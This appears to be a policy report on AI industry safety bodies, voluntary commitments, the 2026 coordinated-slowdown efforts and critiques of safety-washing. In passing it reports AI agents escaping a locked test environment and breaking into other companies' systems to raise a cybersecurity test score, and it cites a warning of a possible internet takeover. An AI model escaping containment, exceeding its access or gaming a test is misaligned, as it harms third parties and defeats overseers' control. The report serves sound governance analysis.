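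It also partly tested whether a company would follow its own safety rule. For a model at the Critical level, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue under its strictest security controls and kept much of the remaining work paused. Whether this complied with the rule depends on whether those controls were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself.

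In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached this level, but Astra reached it before the revision was finished. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold.

### Have companies kept their promises?

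Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against the eight commitments that began in July 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

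The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3 percent. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting model weights. The method cannot distinguish a broken promise from one kept in private, so some of these companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

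Companies could earn other points easily. Many got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they did not make models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a US government consortium, so companies could keep that promise without joining the Frontier Model Forum. More importantly, none of the 30 indicators measures how long a company tested a model or whether it delayed one, so a lab could score well even if it rushed a release.

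There are fewer systematic checks on the Seoul commitments of May 2024, whose signatories promised to plan for unacceptable dangers. Developers would naturally put such a plan in a frontier AI framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, counts twelve developers that have published one. The edition with this count lists the version of Anthropic's policy that was in force from May 2025 to February 2026.

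Publishing a plan is a minimal requirement, but the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that one signatory, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had not published one after two years. The institute also found that some of the published frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. These gaps matter because a company under pressure to race can interpret a vague threshold in its own favour.

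The institute's Index covers more than the White House study but depends more on judgement. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and company survey answers collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which includes having a strategy for keeping very powerful AI under control. The institute is not a neutral publisher, because it has campaigned for a pause, but the experts assigned the grades rather than its staff.

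### Members compared with non-members

Forum members did better in both studies. The Index averages below are simple means of the companies' scores, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0.

| Measure | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, evidence to the end of 2024 | 74.4 percent on average (6 companies) | 40.7 percent on average (10 companies) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 2.07 on average (4 companies) | 0.64 on average (5 companies) |
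| Change in Index grade since the previous edition | 1 rose, 1 fell, 2 stayed the same | 3 fell, 1 stayed the same, 1 was new |

In each study, every Forum member scored higher than every non-member. Credit for membership itself explains little of the gap of about 34 points in the White House study. Seven companies got a point for sharing information about risks through a forum, mostly because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. If all six members were among the seven, removing that indicator would reduce the gap by only about two points.

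A bigger complication is that the six members were also among the seven companies that signed the White House commitments first, in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 36.7 percent. One company's low score is not enough to separate the effect of staying out from the company's other differences. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

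Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, about seven months before the study's cutoff for evidence, yet each scored 66.7 percent, more than any non-member. Seven months is a short time to build a safety programme, so they probably had much of what earned those points before they joined.

The Index is biased towards companies that disclose a lot. All four members it graded answered the institute's survey, but only Z.ai did among the other five companies. The Index did not cover Amazon or Microsoft. The changes in grades are more interesting than the grades themselves, because they compare each company with its own past, and non-members' grades fell more often. But the changes cover eight companies over about half a year, and the latest edition added two indicators, on major incidents and military use.

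### More frameworks, and more alike

The best evidence that these bodies reduced the pressure to race comes from the companies' safety frameworks. One company had published a framework in September 2023. METR later counted twelve companies with one, including some outside the Forum. Companies also borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework as a source for its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI also names the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use in assessing risks, and Google DeepMind cites the Forum's technical reports.

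These references show that companies read each other's work and the Forum's, but not that anyone delayed a model as a result. The Forum also shares credit for such policies with others. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy two months after the Forum's launch, well before the Forum had issued any guidance on them.

Similar frameworks can still weaken racing pressure indirectly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. New York's law requires developers of the most advanced models to describe in detail how they handle each part of their framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of $1 million or more, according to Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). Legal penalties also apply to competitors that never joined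 the Forum. They punish companies more for failing to disclose than for developing models quickly, so they only partly resemble the penalty in the two-lab example, but they make breaches easier to see.

Shared findings may also let companies run safeguards with fewer resources. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20 units of computing power for every 100 it monitors. If a rival shared a method that halved this, OpenAI would save 10 units and have less reason to skip the monitoring. The Forum's exchange of warnings may help in the same way, though the Forum has published no figures. Such savings help more with safeguards that run alongside a model than with a three-month test, where the main burden is the delay.

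### Why the effect is hard to measure

Companies choose whether to join the Forum, and the Forum admits only those that already have a record of safety work. Members therefore differed from non-members before they joined, so comparing the two groups cannot by itself show whether membership changed how companies behave.

New laws arrived in the same years. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. METR (2025) based a template for company frameworks mainly on the EU's code of practice and California's law, so companies that follow it will produce similar documents whether or not they belong to the Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. xAI was not a Forum member,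 so its change is more likely to reflect the law or public pressure.

The Forum may also influence non-members, since it publishes most of its guidance and any developer can copy a member's framework. If non-members improved this way, the gap between members and non-members would understate the Forum's effect. Selection makes the gap overstate it, and the published scores do not show which error is larger.

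No one can observe how the industry would have behaved without these bodies, either. Suppose labs tested each new model for 24 weeks in 2023 and, without the Forum, competition would have cut this to 4 weeks by 2026. If the Forum's work kept testing at 8 weeks, it would have doubled the length of testing, but an observer would see only a fall from 24 weeks to 8. The observer would see the same fall if the Forum had no effect and testing would have dropped to 8 weeks anyway. Worse behaviour over time therefore doesn't show whether the Forum was useful.

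## What happened when labs tried to slow down together in 2026?

In September 2026 the leaders of four competing labs said publicly that AI development should slow down. They did not say by how much, and they announced no joint way to check whether labs were slowing down. The delays on public record that year came from one company's decisions or from the US government. The episode is the most direct test so far of whether the existing bodies could arrange conditional restraint, in which a lab slows down if its rivals do the same. Neither the Partnership nor the Forum had a visible part in it.

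### The employees' statement

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, without meaningful human oversight. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* quotes the company as wanting "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic planned to spend the next few months working out with rivals, researchers and governments whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

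Anthropic also said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. That is weaker than a promise, and two labs that both took this position could keep going fast while each waited for the other to slow down first.

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. On 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published the *Pacing the Frontier* statement about the pressure not to slow down alone. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

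The signatories wanted US government support for an international effort to build the tools for a stop or a pause. They did not ask for either one, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

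Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Their support makes the statement better evidence of what the companies were willing to accept, though endorsing it required little of them because it asked a government to do the work.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

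On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. Around the same time, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, then publicly resigned over the risks.

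On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly. Amodei argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also warned that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a devoted group, and that a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

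Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluations. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

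Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would also give access to outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic but also sells it much of its data-centre capacity, wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also agreed on the need for a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). None of the reported replies contained a limit, a date or a test, but they were enough to bring on the antitrust lawsuit.

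Amodei's position was narrower than some headlines suggested. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei instead wanted legislation to include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He said Anthropic had already taken some voluntary steps in this direction.

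Amodei also conceded that Anthropic influences its rivals' safety practices most when it leads the field, and that leading speeds the field up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy draws other companies into competing on both safety and capability. That is a poor trade if, as he believes, even the best lab's safety work is far from adequate.

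### What OpenAI did alone

OpenAI stopped some of its work at least twice. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, and in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It released GPT-6 Astra, the model at the centre of the August precautions, on 3 September, only 16 days after the announcement.

The later pause was broader. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and it now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

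Both pauses followed failures at OpenAI, which did not make either one conditional on a rival pausing too. They show that a leading lab can stop for days or weeks and stay in business, but a short pause after an accident is weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year.

The US government also delayed particular models. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

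### What the labs agreed, and where the Forum was

| Event | Who took part | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of 28 July | Lab employees, with backing from OpenAI and Anthropic | An endorsed request to the US government |
| Call of 12 September | Amodei, then Altman, Musk and Hassabis | An endorsed aim with no terms |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Separate decisions by each company |
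| Training pauses | OpenAI | One company acting alone |
| Planned standards body | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Joint work on a plan |
| White House accord of 29 September | Six AI and chip companies | Voluntary commitments to the government |

The table lists no public agreement between labs to slow down. The closest the companies came was agreeing on a plan to set up a standards body.

The Forum might have helped in private, for example by passing details of the Hugging Face attack between members, but there is no public evidence that it arranged a slowdown. One reason is that its sharing agreement doesn't cover training plans or release dates. It has also announced no penalties, and Musk's company is not a member. The legal doubts that led Anthropic to request an antitrust exemption also apply to talks held inside the Forum.

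The labs could have tried to change the Forum's rules. Instead, they looked to Washington and then started planning a new body, which suggests they did not regard the Forum as a place for decisions about speed. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed a procedure for pausing together in 2023, but no body had adopted it.

### The planned Standards Authority

The new body began as a proposal from a founding member of the Forum. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July, Hassabis called for a US standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. A model would count as frontier-class if it crossed thresholds on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. At first, labs would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown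 to work, models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States.

Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger required it, which would have given them a permanent institution for conditional restraint. He told Axios that most board members should be independent and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. Amodei wanted a government agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block unsafe models. But by mid-July he, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

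The federal version moved quickly at first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan later stalled. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. This account comes from 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information that relied on unnamed sources.

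The three companies continued without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that all three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not announced a launch by early December.

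#### What it would borrow from FINRA

The Standards Authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, so expulsion can put them out of business. FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it, and its public governors must outnumber those from the industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

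| Function | The Forum | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six frontier developers | US brokerage firms | Undecided, with three labs planning it |
| Standards | Publishes advice | Writes binding rules | Would set standards for testing before release |
| Checks | Leaves testing to members and outside experts | Inspects firms | Would support outside testing, and might test models itself |
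| Incidents | Passes voluntary warnings between members | Requires firms to report certain events | Would set rules for reporting incidents |
| Auditors | Publishes guidance on outside assessment | Relies mainly on its own examiners | Would certify independent auditors |
| Company promises | Requires members to publish safety guidelines | Enforces its rules | Would spell out how labs should carry out past promises |
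| Penalties | None published | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not yet set out |
| Government supervision | None | SEC | None in the current plan |

The Standards Authority would do several things that the Forum does not. Certifying auditors may be the most useful, since customers and regulators could then tell a serious audit from a lenient one. But under the reported plan, the Authority could not fine labs and would have no federal agency behind it. A lab that left or lost its membership could keep selling its models. In the two-lab example, a lab gains 2 points by going fast, so a critical report from the Authority would deter it only if the resulting loss of customers or reputation outweighed that gain.

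The reported functions also leave out the slowdown role in Hassabis's proposal. Losing federal oversight probably made that role harder to keep, because a private agreement to delay models could violate antitrust law.

#### Who might be left out

Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of assessments, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This gap is odd because Hassabis had warned that dangerous abilities could exist within 18 months in open models that no government could control, and his own proposal covered both open and closed frontier models, wherever they came from.

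Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those labs, so he has an interest too. But he raised a fair question about who writes the rules, since three labs are designing a body that would define which models need testing. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested reducing the labs' conflict of interest by using only money from outside the industry to define "safe" and "tested". The labs would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons.

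The possible leaders included two former White House officials and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though the working group had not yet contacted everyone on its list. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and officials sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding one.

### The White House accord

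On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

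The accord covers some companies that the labs' own bodies do not, including SpaceX, which has never joined the Forum. Meta and Nvidia also signed, although their chief executives had resisted new regulation that summer. Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, did not sign. The commitments are voluntary, and none of the announced steps limits how fast a company may develop its models. A company also has some power over an auditor that it chooses and pays. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this kind of arrangement to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

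The White House and some leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a route to self-regulation. He writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally prefers markets to regulation, but even he thought the commitment left important questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

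### Assessors inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the most concrete part of Amodei's plan within about two months. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

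In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This goes further than the tests the two labs ran on each other in 2025, which covered only released models. An assessor inside the company can look at training and at models that customers never see, and METR now works inside two direct competitors. If both labs allowed it, METR could in principle confirm to each that the other was keeping a promise to slow down, without revealing trade secrets. Neither lab has announced such a promise so far. Each company also invited its own assessors, and their access depends on the company's consent, not on a law.

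### Why a slowdown is hard to verify

Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if others did so verifiably, and a small extension of the two-lab example shows how much depends on verification. Suppose lab A is careful unless its checks suggest that lab B is going fast, in which case A goes fast too. If B goes fast, its payoff is 8 if A fails to detect it and 3 if A does. If A detects it with probability *q*, B's expected payoff from going fast is 8 − 5*q*.

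Checks can also wrongly accuse a careful lab. When that happens, A goes fast while B is still being careful, and B earns 1 instead of 6. If the probability of a false accusation is *f*, being careful is worth an average of 6 − 5*f* to B, which is better than going fast only if *q* − *f* is more than 0.4. Checks that catch 70 percent of breaches (*q* = 0.7) are therefore good enough if they raise false alarms 10 percent of the time (*f* = 0.1), but not if they raise them 40 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but a lab deciding whether to trust its rival's slowdown has to consider both missed breaches and false alarms.

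A body coordinating a slowdown also has to know what to measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed. The definition is sensible, but there is no settled science for measuring capability. Benchmarks become too easy, and a model can change after testing. Computing power is easier to count but can mislead. If a lab cuts the computing power it uses for training by 20 percent while better methods make each unit 30 percent more productive, its effective training effort rises by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Such gaps between computing power and effective effort become more likely as AI does more of the research.

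Monitoring releases would miss the models that labs keep private. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to sell. A lab could therefore hold back its products for six months while using a stronger private model to build the next one.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how fast a lab would have moved if it hadn't slowed down. If a company moves a release from June to September and calls this pacing, the model may simply have been late. An assessor who had seen the company's plans in March could judge the claim, which is a good reason to have assessors in place before anyone agrees to slow down.

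A slowdown is harder to verify across borders, because an American assessor has no right to enter a Chinese lab. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this would not show either country whether the other's labs were still training. The AI Futures Project favours an international effort, but suggests it may be better in practice to start with rules at home, where a government can send in inspectors.

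## Were the critics right to call these bodies weak or safety-washing?

The critics were mostly right that the Partnership and the Forum are weak, but they have given much less evidence of safety-washing. A body is weak if companies would behave much the same without it. Safety-washing means taking credit for safety that the work does not deliver, often to fend off regulation. To prove it, a critic has to compare a body's claims with its results, or show that officials held back a law because the body existed. A weak body that claims little is not safety-washing. Politicians could also use even an effective body as a reason to avoid a stricter law.

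### Access Now leaves the Partnership

The digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership with reservations in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. Access Now's *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* called ethical principles only a first step, to be followed by new and binding safeguards.

Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so deeply that the Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now. It wanted "red lines" around some uses of AI and an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance.

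The Partnership was badly placed to support a ban on facial recognition. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020), partners such as the ACLU and Amnesty International had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft, which helped found the Partnership, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

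Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

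Asking for more time was reasonable in 2020. The best support for Lyons's reply is the synthetic media framework, with its required case studies, which came a little over two years later. But Access Now had identified a lasting problem. Civil society groups had no way to make a company do something the company opposed, even though most partners were already non-profits when Access Now left.

### The charge of ethics washing

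Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership, accused the Partnership of helping companies resist strict legal limits, a more serious charge than weakness. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame argued that a technology can face no legal limits, moderate rules that hardly affect profits, or strict limits and bans, and that companies usually accept either of the first two but oppose the third. In Ochigame's view, talk of "ethical AI" helps companies because it turns attention from whether to use a technology to how to improve it.

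Ochigame saw an example firsthand in November 2018, when the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for California's Judicial Council about a bail reform bill. The bill abolished cash bail but expanded the use of software that estimates a defendant's risk. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed using such software to decide whether to jail people before trial, partly because it relies on arrest and conviction records that reflect biased policing. They thought the draft statement treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix.

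The staff then added that many experts believed a court could never justly detain someone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a "meek concession". Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab, complained privately that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame reports that Ito and Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, met in January 2019 and discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had intended something better. Neither man responded to The Intercept.

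This is one participant's account, but it quotes messages from the time and shows that the Partnership tried to influence how California carried out a law while describing itself as a resource for policymakers. The commercial motive is less clear. Ochigame acknowledges that none of the major member companies sold pretrial software, and in 2020 the Partnership opposed the federal prison tool PATTERN outright.

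Facial recognition fits the argument better, since several founders had products to protect. In 2019, San Francisco and three other cities passed strict bans, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law requiring technical measures such as bias tests. The Partnership's silence was convenient for Microsoft but did not prevent the bans.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a broader charge, telling university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He criticised Facebook's $7.5 million gift for an ethics centre in Munich and the European Union's ethics guidelines, which he had helped write as one of 52 experts. In an opinion piece excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*,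 he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that the final guidelines left out.

Christoph Lütge, who headed the Munich centre, answered that the ethical test should be the outcome, whatever the company's motives. By that test, the evidence for Metzinger's argument is mixed. The EU later passed binding rules on AI, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation, although they may have delayed it.

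Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, described ethics as the new "industry self-regulation" and proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical scheme seriously:

1. It involves everyone affected, early and regularly.
2. It allows independent outside oversight.
3. It explains how and why it reached its decisions.
4. It has a stable list of standards and can justify them.
5. It does not replace human rights.
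6. It states how its commitments relate to the law, especially where the two conflict.

The Partnership does well on the first criterion but did less well on the third, at least in 2020, when it rarely revealed which members had contributed to a policy paper. The Forum is weaker on participation because only its member companies have directors on its board. It is clearer about the law, stating that its exchange of warnings is separate from any duty to report incidents to a government. Neither body meets the second criterion in the way that matters most for racing, because neither has an independent overseer to check whether members follow its guidance.

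Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against dismissing ethics as trivial because companies have misused the word. The same caution applies to safety. The virology test that the Forum's members helped pay for can reveal a dangerous ability in a model even if those members mention the test in their publicity.

### Future dangers and present harms

Critics attacked the Forum on the day it was announced. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said that fear of machines that "come alive and take over" distracted people from data theft, surveillance and insecure gig work. She wanted government to impose rules from outside, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*. Harrison Dupré wrote sarcastically in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, "Because self-regulation ..."

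West, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a more precise objection. In the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, she noted that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that exempted everything the company already sold. The Forum's original definition of a frontier model had the same loophole, but the Forum has since closed it by broadening the definition.

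Bender's objection looks weaker than it did in 2023. The Forum's main subjects include cyberattacks, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The Forum's agenda also didn't stop governments from acting on present harms. The EU, for example, required labels on AI-generated media. But she was right that the Forum would leave many of those harms to others. It has no workstream on surveillance or working conditions, and its sharing agreement does not cover chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users. The Partnership has done more on such problems, but it has much less power over frontier models than it would need to address them.

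### Do safety rules protect the largest labs?

Some supporters of open-weight models think the large labs use safety to keep out competitors. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licensing and for export controls on frontier models. It also objects to state measures that make developers liable when others misuse or modify their models. Such liability is hardest on open-weight developers, because they cannot cut off a customer who misuses a model. Many of the measures exempt cheap or small models, so an open model loses its exemption at about the point it becomes good enough to compete.

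Fixed costs also favour large companies. If a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a lab that earns $10 billion, but half from a start-up that earns $20 million. In 2019, Ochigame similarly suggested that some big companies might prefer mild regulation to none. Secrecy can add to smaller companies' disadvantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with a federal review process whose rules the government had not published.

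Forkast, a trade news site, describes the dispute as one between companies that profit when AI is scarce and companies that profit when it spreads. That description is fair but incomplete, because a rule can help a company and still be justified. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may deserve stricter treatment if its developer plans to publish the weights. Rules are suspicious when their burden depends more on a developer's size or business model than on the danger its models pose.

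The argument that safety rules favour incumbents is stronger against particular laws, and against the Standards Authority that three labs are planning, than against the Forum. Meta belonged to the Forum while releasing open-weight models, and small developers can read most of the Forum's guidance for free. Individual members, rather than the Forum, lobbied for licences. But those members could use the Forum's definitions and thresholds in their lobbying, and a threshold written by six large companies may suit those companies even if nobody planned it.

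### The case for the defence

Defenders of the Forum first point to its members' expertise. The founders said it would draw on members' technical and operational knowledge, and outsiders do have trouble finding weaknesses in a model they can reach only through a public website. The nuclear industry used similar expertise by having experienced plant staff inspect one another's plants. But while expertise is a reason to involve the labs' staff, it does not by itself justify letting the labs decide what happens after a bad result.

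A voluntary body can also move faster than a legislature. In the launch announcement published by Google, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the Forum "well-positioned to act quickly". Its record on speed is uneven. The Forum took 20 months to reach an agreement on sharing information and 22 months to publish a common biological threshold. Speed is a better argument for the warnings companies send each other, since a company can tell its rivals about a jailbreak within hours, faster than any legislature could pass a rule.

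Finally, later laws can build on voluntary practice. Lawmakers can learn from a few years of trial and error which tests work and which terms are too vague. At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum offered to contribute to work on AI by the G7, the OECD and a joint US-EU council. This is the defenders' strongest argument, but it holds only if lawmakers go on to pass a law.

### What happened in the chemical industry

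The Responsible Care program shows what can happen when an industry writes rules and nobody enforces them. The main trade association of US chemical companies created it in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

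The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no targets. Each company chose its own, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used a federal database of toxic chemical releases reported by factories, and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996.

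King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the amount of each that triggers emergency action after a spill. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They compared each factory's emissions with an estimate of what a factory of its size and type would normally emit that year. A factory that emitted more counted as dirty for its kind, and a company's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size.

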